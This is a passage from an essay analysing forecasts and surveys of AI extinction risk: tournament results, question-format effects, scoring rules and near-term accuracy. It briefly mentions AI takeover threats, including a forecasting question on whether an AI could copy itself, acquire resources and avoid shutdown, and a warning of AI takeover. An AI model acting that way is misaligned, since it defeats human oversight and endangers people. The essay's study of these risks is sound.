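The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 also fell during the tournament, from 6 per cent to 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. Karger warns against reading much into this. News about AI safety may have reassured people, and about half of all the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Still, any belief among the experts that extinction would be an immense loss evidently didn't stop their median from falling.

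### People who fear everything

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. We would expect this if the thought of extinction inflated every estimate. The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates was also similar for two very different dangers. AI experts' estimate of the probability of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear extinction was about seven times as high.

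Karger offers other explanations for the correlation. Some people may think civilisation is fragile, and others that it recovers from almost anything, and either belief would affect their estimates for every danger. The dangers could also be connected. If AI makes it easier to design a virus or start a nuclear war, someone who expects rapid AI progress should worry more about viruses and nuclear weapons too. People may also differ in how readily they use very small numbers, whatever the subject. This last explanation is easy to check, because someone who habitually gives high numbers should also overestimate the chance of being struck by lightning.

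AI and nuclear experts give higher estimates by similar margins, which is hard to attribute to longtermism in particular. People who spend their careers on a danger probably thought it was serious when they chose the subject, and they know more ways it could lead to disaster. Both could be true of a nuclear expert who never thinks about the far future.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

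That would be a bias, and it could make estimates of AI extinction too high. But it would affect someone who got the idea from a film in the same way, and it could also keep a sceptic's estimate too low. Results on short-range questions haven't settled who was right, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

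### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the charitable foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks they read, debated online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical concerned participant put in 31.

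| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

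The severe harms in the last row include extinction but also very low wellbeing and a major fall in population.

By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Learning the answer to even the best of these questions would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average.

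The two groups seem to disagree about how fast the world changes. The sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow, so they found it hard to believe that humanity could disappear within decades. The concerned group's starting point was the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

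The institute didn't test whether beliefs about how much future generations matter explain the gap, but its forecasts for the next 1,000 years give some indirect evidence. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, extinction in 2500 would destroy almost as much of the future as extinction in 2090. Someone whose estimates rose with the size of the loss should therefore overestimate both. But the concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' for this century and only a third higher for the millennium. The comparison is imperfect, because the longer forecast covered more kinds of harm and the sceptics' 30 per cent left less room for a higher estimate. Still, it suggests that the groups disagree mostly about timing. Many sceptics considered even their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high.

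A commenter on the institute's post suggested that stakes could still affect people's estimates. If people in AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, so they would lose a sense of purpose if they gave up their estimate. A superforecaster who moved from 0.1 to 2 per cent would lose very little. This motive doesn't require longtermism, since saving eight billion people would make anyone important, but a longtermist could feel it more strongly.

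### Recent surveys

Surveys since the tournament have included many more people, but their questions cover different outcomes. Answers about human disempowerment or the death of a tenth of humanity can't be compared directly with answers about extinction.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
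| American public, 2024 | Human extinction from any cause within 100 years | 5% |
| Leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| Panel of AI experts, May and June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |
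| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Human extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed the largest group, 2,778 researchers. About half of them answered the version of the question in the table. Their median was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Most AI researchers are not known for longtermism, so the result suggests that people can give AI a probability of several per cent without caring about the distant future. These figures are not estimates for extinction alone.

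*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates depend on who answers. When the audience at Harvard was asked almost the same question before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who doubted the danger had less reason to come. It also mentions two further years of AI progress and small changes to the question. Self-selection is probably also why the 59 leading figures in the table worry more than other experts, since they chose to work on the problem. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, so none was as low as 1 per cent.

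The expert panel's answers are an unusually clear example of evidence changing an estimate. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking the same people to imagine two versions of 2030, one in which AI is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
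|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The stakes for humanity are the same in both versions, but the forecast for 2100 is five times as high in the second. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of AI extinction at a quarter of their probability of AI catastrophe. If the same proportion applies here, the panel's forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

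An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a Metaculus estimate of about 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI contributes about 3 percentage points. It also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given estimates of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews while continuing to build AI. It lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at under 0.01 per cent.

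### Finding people who are equally informed

We would have to compare longtermists with people who know as much as they do to learn whether longtermism raises estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows why this is hard. Of the 111 AI experts he surveyed, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking that Thorstad criticises. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

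Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps only people who already worry learn them. The safety researchers in Field's study knew more about the theory of AI risk than the other experts but slightly less about machine learning, so neither group was better informed about both. Only about a tenth of the people he invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

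Field found two clusters of opinion among experts about what AI will be like. Some see it as a tool that people can switch off, and others see it as an agent that could resist. Safety researchers were the most likely to agree that some AI systems might deserve moral concern. But none of the survey's nine statements was about the value of future generations, so it can't show whether longtermism would predict people's fears once their beliefs about AI were taken into account.

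Surveys of effective altruists ask what people prioritise, not how likely they think extinction is. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that respondents gave AI risks and global health the highest priority, and that highly engaged respondents rated AI risks particularly highly. A summary by Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that the priority given to AI has risen steadily since the survey first included it. Nuclear security fell to its lowest rating in 2024.

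The size of the future alone doesn't easily explain that divergence. Extinction by nuclear war would be exactly as bad as extinction by AI, and AI changed between 2015 and 2024 while the potential size of the future did not. But people can also give a cause higher priority because it has become easier to make progress on or because their friends now work on it, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about probabilities.

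In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked ordinary Americans in 2022 and 2024 how likely human extinction is within a century. The median answer was 5 per cent both times, and about three quarters of people said 1 per cent or more. The median in China was 15 per cent in 2023.

Few of these people reasoned like Bostrom. The Americans surveyed in 2024 ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities for society, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The 2022 group, asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority, gave a median answer of 30 per cent. So people can put the chance of extinction at several per cent without thinking that a small chance of it outweighs everything else. Their figures may not mean much, however, since asking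 differently can lower the public's answers by several orders of magnitude.

### Takeover and extinction

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate Shendruk criticised, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is more than three times the tournament experts' median for 2100, a deadline decades later, though the experts gave their estimates before four years of very fast progress. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Hubinger also considered current models low-risk.

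Two months later, Forbes Australia reported on a talk in which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant AI systems seizing control, which people might survive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. If he is right, someone who gives takeover a 40 per cent chance should give extinction through takeover a 10 per cent chance. A journalist who reported the 40 per cent as the chance of extinction would overstate that risk fourfold.

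The same confusion can make a group look more alarmed than it is. One of the 59 leading figures surveyed in February 2026 put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment significantly likely, and doubted that disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Readers who see only the group's median of 25 per cent could easily mistake it for the probability that everyone dies.

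### The complaint that effective altruists understate the risk

Critics suspect that people in AI safety exaggerate their estimates of extinction risk to show commitment, while some people inside the community suspect that effective altruists understate theirs in public to sound reasonable.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. One respondent later wrote that it felt odd to give 65 per cent to outcomes that reputable effective altruists would probably put at only 10 per cent. The respondent also mentioned worrying about making the community look weird, but answered truthfully because the survey seemed anonymous.

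A person who feels odd about an anonymous estimate of 65 per cent might well give a lower one on television. But this is one person's guess about what others would say, and, as the respondent pointed out, the outcome being estimated was far broader than extinction. It included futures in which humanity survives happily but wastes most of its potential.

A participant in the 2022 tournament who put the probability of AI extinction at 22 per cent had a similar suspicion. This participant thought others had taken Ord's 10 per cent, which appeared in the background material, as the extreme "doomer" view and didn't want to seem even crazier by going above it. If so, the most famous longtermist estimate led people who believed the probability was 20 or 30 per cent to report 10.

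People could exaggerate or understate the probability of AI extinction, depending on who is listening. A researcher might tell colleagues 30 per cent to show that she takes the problem seriously and tell a minister 5 per cent so that he doesn't end the meeting. Neither the colleagues nor the minister could tell from the number what she believed.

### When a high estimate comes first

Even if a survey found that longtermists give much higher estimates of AI extinction risk than other equally informed people, longtermism might not be the cause. A high estimate is a good reason to become a longtermist.

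A common objection to longtermism is that we have no idea how to affect the world a million years from now. Someone who thinks AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone this century, and that research could lower it, can reply that whether humans exist at all in a million years may depend on what people do in the next few decades. That reply will be much less convincing to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, and they may reasonably decide that caring about the far future makes little practical difference.

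Fear of AI can also lead people to longtermism through social contact. A computer scientist who becomes frightened of AI will look for others who take the danger seriously, and many of them will be longtermists. She may read *The Precipice* for its chapter on AI and be persuaded by its chapters on future generations.

Trust in long theoretical arguments could also produce both beliefs. The concerned group in the follow-up project trusted such arguments more than the sceptics did, and the cases for longtermism and for AI extinction are both of this kind. People who trust these arguments would tend to accept both, even if neither belief influenced the other.

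The order of events would help separate these explanations. If stakes inflate estimates, a person's estimate should rise after she becomes a longtermist, even if she learned nothing new about AI. If fear of AI leads people to longtermism, her estimate should already have been high. A researcher could follow a few thousand students through university, asking them every year about both AI and future generations. The researcher would also need to track what they read, because a student who joins an effective altruist group hears new arguments about AI and about the future at the same time.

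Coleman and colleagues avoided the problem with an experiment they ran on 568 Americans in 2023. They randomly assigned half of the participants to spend 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, with examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands of people. Then everyone estimated the probability of human extinction this century.

The trained group's median estimate was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the untrained group. The trained group would have given higher estimates if learning that stakes can outweigh a low probability made people inflate the probability. The training also didn't make them give extinction a higher priority.

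One possible reason is that the training removed a motive to exaggerate. People who think only likely dangers deserve attention have to call extinction likely to argue that it matters, whereas people who understand expected value can call it unlikely and still want to prevent it. Another is that practising on improbable disasters may have made small numbers come to mind more easily. The training was also about expected value, not the trillions of people who might live in the future. Coleman and colleagues separately asked 251 other Americans how bad extinction would be and how likely it is, and published the data. Anyone can use the data to check whether the people who think extinction would be worst also think it most likely, but the data can't show which belief came first.

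## How question format and scoring affect small probabilities

In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, a short lesson on expected value more than halved the median estimate of the probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute produced a far larger change by asking the question differently.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same dangers. They answered in percentages, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent. The researchers then surveyed the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also changed the answer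 format, asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

AI accounted for 40 per cent of the total in the first version and half in the second. People seem to have had a fairly steady view of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but very little idea of how to express that danger as a number.

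The second survey changed both the form of the answer and the information people had, so we can't tell which mattered more. A better experiment would separate the two by showing some people the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 per cent, and having others answer "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five. Answering a second time may also have made some people think their first answer was wrong.

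Asking for a probability as a percentage can easily push the estimate up. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of elections or rain, where they lie between about 5 and 95, and they have to write 0.0001 per cent to express one in a million. Simply asking about a tiny probability may also raise the estimate. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat such a probability as zero until someone asks them about it, and then give it too much weight.

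People also generally find a 5 per cent chance less threatening than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore accept 0.1 per cent, but find 1 in 1,000 alarmingly high and write 1 in a million instead.

The "1 in X" format can push an estimate down just as easily, because X has no upper limit and respondents can quickly add three more zeros. The examples also suggest what sort of answer is suitable. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the survey without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything listed.

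The resulting figures are hard to believe. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from any cause would make nuclear war, engineered viruses, AI and everything else combined only about ten times as dangerous as a ten-kilometre asteroid, for which the earlier figure was 1 in 150 million.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, but it shows why researchers hope that familiar risks will help people estimate unfamiliar ones. However, nobody can check an estimate of AI extinction against a known death rate, and Karger accepts that going from lightning to AI is difficult.

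A verbal scale avoids the problem of zeros but hides how much respondents disagree. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* mentions an earlier survey in which an estimated 66 per cent of American adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Some could have meant 1 in 100 and others 1 in 30 million.

The medians in the table also don't show the high answers that some people still gave. If five people in a hundred had answered 1 in 10, the mean would have been at least 0.5 per cent, even with a median of 1 in 30 million.

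### What the public's answers mean for the charge

The institute recruited these people through an online survey platform, without selecting them for an interest in the far future, yet they still estimated 2 per cent. A critic therefore can't treat an estimate of 1 or 2 per cent as a sign of longtermism. The stakes also can't explain the gap between answers to the two versions of the question, because both ask about extinction. If the thought of extinction alone kept people from giving estimates near zero, most of this group would not have answered one in many millions.

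Longtermists who answer in percentages may overestimate small probabilities because of the question format, as other people do, rather than because of the value they place on the future. Both could also raise their estimates, and the survey can't rule that out because it didn't compare longtermists with other people. A researcher could ask both groups the question in both formats. If high stakes hold longtermists' estimates up, those estimates should fall less than other people's when the format changes from percentages to "1 in X".

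Nobody knows how much the second version would lower experts' estimates. Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters. A year later the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work, and no test on experts seems to have been published since. An institute employee guessed that wording affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts already had considered opinions, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

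That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the new wording lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the median would fall from 3 per cent to about 1 in 33,000, and the expected loss among people now alive would fall from 240 million lives to 240,000.

Older evidence suggests that the wording of a question affects even AI experts' answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked experts about future milestones in two ways. One version asked for the year by which a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person would give matching answers to both, but the wording made a difference on every prediction question, and the researchers averaged the two versions. These questions were about dates,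 so the results don't show how much wording affects estimates of the chance of extinction.

Inconsistent answers can reveal a problem before the outcome is known. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a 5 per cent chance this century, and later gives it a 1 per cent chance in each year. If that yearly risk lasted for 75 years, the total would be about 53 per cent. At least one of her answers must be wrong, and a reluctance to go below 1 per cent would explain the yearly figure.

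### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record wouldn't expose such a floor in practice. They compare the forecaster mentioned earlier, who knows every true probability but never reports less than 1 per cent, with one who always reports the true probability. The two answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

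Narayanan and Kapoor consider two common scores. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score less. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

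The numbers are so large because the floor rarely matters and luck always does. Call the floor ε. If an event has a true probability p below ε, the better forecaster's expected advantage on the log score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Only one question in a hundred is of this kind. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Meanwhile each score varies a great deal, because someone who correctly says 70 per cent will look foolish three times in ten. If V is the variance of a single score, the difference between the two forecasters' averages after N forecasts each has a variance of 2V/N. To be ahead 95 per cent of the time, the better forecaster's expected advantage has to be about 1.64 standard deviations, which requires

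N ≈ 2.7 × 2V / (advantage)².

Narayanan and Kapoor were estimating orders of magnitude, so they left out the constants and used 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With the constants included, the log score requires about two billion forecasts. After 100 million forecasts, the better forecaster would have the better score only about 64 per cent of the time.

### When both answer the same questions

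The result depends heavily on giving the two forecasters different questions. Forecasting tournaments usually compare people on the same questions, so luck mostly cancels out. If both forecasters say 70 per cent and the event doesn't happen, they lose the same amount. Their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent.

Under the log score, the difference between the two on a single question then has an average of about ε²/4, as before, and a variance that is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is

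N ≈ 2.7 × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε²,

or roughly 10/ε². With a floor of 1 per cent, that is about 110,000 questions.

| | Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figure | Different questions, with constants | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier score | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

This calculation uses a bell curve, which fits such rare events poorly, but a more exact method still gives under 150,000 for the log score. The Brier score also no longer appears weak when the questions are the same.

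No human forecaster will answer 110,000 questions, but a test made up entirely of rare events would need only about 1,100. The other 109,000 or so cover events with a probability above 1 per cent, where the two forecasters agree, so they don't help distinguish one forecaster from the other.

The track record needed to tell two forecasters apart could be much shorter if most of the events were far rarer than 1 per cent. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that outcome would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A second forecaster who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance would have expected none to happen. The result therefore favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1, and the gap between their total log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

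Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". Asking forecasters about a few hundred suitable events would be enough to detect the kind of floor they describe. It wouldn't show that one in a million was right, because 300 independent events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would also all fail to happen about three quarters of the time. About three million independent events would have to fail to happen to count against one in a million as strongly as 300 would count against 1%.

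The calculation also requires the events to be independent. If the 300 questions ask whether 300 particular banks will fail this year, one financial crisis could cause many of them to fail, so a year with few or no failures is much weaker evidence than it would be if the failures were independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about overall scores is stronger. Under the log score, the average penalty for giving a one-in-a-million event a 1 per cent chance is about the same as for giving a fair coin a 57 per cent chance of heads. Under the Brier score, it is the same as for giving heads a 51 per cent chance. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten thousandfold and still score better overall than other forecasters by being slightly better on elections. Judging whether her small probabilities are trustworthy requires looking at her rare-event questions separately.

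Even a perfect record on questions about risks like lightning and asteroids might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start to expect aliens. A forecaster could give accurate odds for lightning and asteroids by looking up how often they strike, and still give 1 per cent for AI extinction because she has no such frequency to look up.

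### Whether the log score rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate small probabilities. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no success on other questions can offset. She faces no comparable penalty for saying 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability to report the higher end of her range.

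The penalty is a good reason never to say zero about something possible. But the log score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her credence. Suppose she has several candidates for the right probability, and their average, weighted by how plausible she finds each one, is m. If she reports r, her expected score is

m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r).

This is highest when r equals m. The formula does not include the spread of her candidates, so uncertainty gives her no reason to report a number above their mean. The woman in the earlier example gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, so her mean is 0.37 per cent. The table shows how much she should expect to lose by reporting a different number.

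| Report | Expected loss, log score (thousandths) | Expected loss, Brier score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.8 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 7 |
| 0.37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 40 |
| 5% | 38 | 2,100 |

Under both scores, the top of her range is a worse report than her median of 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that a proper score rewards reporting the mean, but they make the much smaller complaint that what we intuitively call someone's true belief may be closer to the median. The mean can be well above the median, but she needs it to calculate expected value, so a score that elicits it hasn't inflated anything.

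The log score penalizes exaggeration more than the infinite penalty suggests. When the right probability p is small, reporting k times p worsens the score by about p × (k − 1 − ln k) on average, compared with reporting p. That is 6.7p for a report ten times too high, but only 1.4p for one ten times too low. Someone who exaggerates loses a little on almost every question, while someone who goes too low scores slightly better than an honest forecaster until one of the rare events happens, and then loses a great deal.

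Forecasters can never suffer that loss on a question about extinction, because nobody would be left to work out the scores. If humanity survives, a forecast of zero gets the best possible score. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say zero, which is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In practice, the log score can't have changed the tournament's long-range results much in either direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the extinction estimates the institute mainly reported were people's own beliefs, for which it offered no reward.

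Someone could design a score that rewards high estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses a proposal to penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. If the log score were multiplied by nine whenever a catastrophe occurred, a forecaster with a credence of 0.1 per cent would do best by reporting about 0.9 per cent. Her reported probability would then already reflect the stakes, and a policymaker who multiplied it by the number of lives at risk would count the stakes twice.

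Karger and colleagues reject the proposal because they think it would confuse forecasters and destroy their credibility. They want policymakers to receive unbiased forecasts first and then decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. If officials ignore risks below 1 per cent, they argue, researchers should educate the officials and leave the forecast alone. They also predict that people who believe catastrophe is near will be the most willing to overestimate the risk and will insist that their overestimates are sincere. This prediction is close to the critics' charge, but Karger and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis to test and have no results.

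Morris describes a related argument by some supporters of the precautionary principle. They say that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, we should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. This might be a sensible rule for deciding which technologies to allow. But if people forget why they adopted the higher figure, they will be left with an estimate a thousand times higher and no evidence for the increase. Morris would rather find out whether good forecasters can tell such numbers apart, for example by testing them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer.

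### Scoring people on one another's answers

Karger described an experiment that supports the tournament's practice of rewarding people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them to forecast events that would soon be settled. One group earned nothing for accuracy, one earned money for being right, and one earned money for guessing what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

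On this measure, the best participants in the tournament were much less worried about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100.

| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments best. If so, people who understand both sides tend to give low estimates, and some of the highest estimates come from people who don't fully understand the opposing arguments.

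Another explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. If most participants give answers near 1 per cent, someone who believes 0.4 per cent and makes this assumption will misjudge the others' answers by less than a percentage point, while someone who believes 32 per cent will be wrong by about 31 points. The second person would rank near the bottom even if 32 per cent were the right answer, because the measure penalises unusual opinions.

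Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that thinking harder helps much when there is so little evidence about AI extinction. The tournament's published medians also make others' answers easier to guess. In a future tournament, participants could start from one of those medians, 0.38 or 3 per cent, and adjust it slightly. Their answers would then agree more closely even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

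### AI progress and the 2025 results

A more ordinary test is to check forecasts on AI questions that have already been settled. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI milestones, and think that success at it is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022.

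The most surprising result came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models.

| What AI achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
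|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a probability of 2.3 per cent happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong. The four results together are stronger evidence, and if they were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all depend on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have been wrong on all four. The evidence is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, although it still favours the experts' probabilities.

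Forecasting errors have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

These results are a warning against rounding small probabilities about AI down to zero. Someone who treated the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent as zero in 2022 would have made no plans for something that happened three years later. The results also weaken the suggestion that low forecasts are sober and high ones come from enthusiasm, since the people who gave the lower numbers were further off.

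Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

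Extinction would require more than the developments these questions cover. A system can win a gold medal without having the goal of harming anyone or the ability to do so. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is improving much faster than she thought should expect powerful systems sooner. If her low estimate of extinction risk depended mainly on those systems being far away, she should raise it. But if it depended on a belief that people will keep such systems under control, the Olympiad result gives her little reason to change it.

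A 2.3 per cent forecast is far above one in a million. On the AI questions that have been settled, forecasters gave too little probability to events that turned out to be a few years away. Those results don't show whether people can tell one chance in ten thousand from one in ten million, which the "1 in X" survey put in doubt.

AI forecasters could soon make that easier to test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. An AI system could answer the 110,000 questions that no human has time for, if researchers could find enough events whose outcomes weren't already available to it. Researchers could also ask it for the chance of AI extinction both as a percentage and as "1 in X", in separate sessions so that the first answer didn't affect the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic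 Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which several AI models already estimate the chance of catastrophe. But Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how quickly AI forecasters' accuracy falls as questions become less like those they have been shown to answer well.
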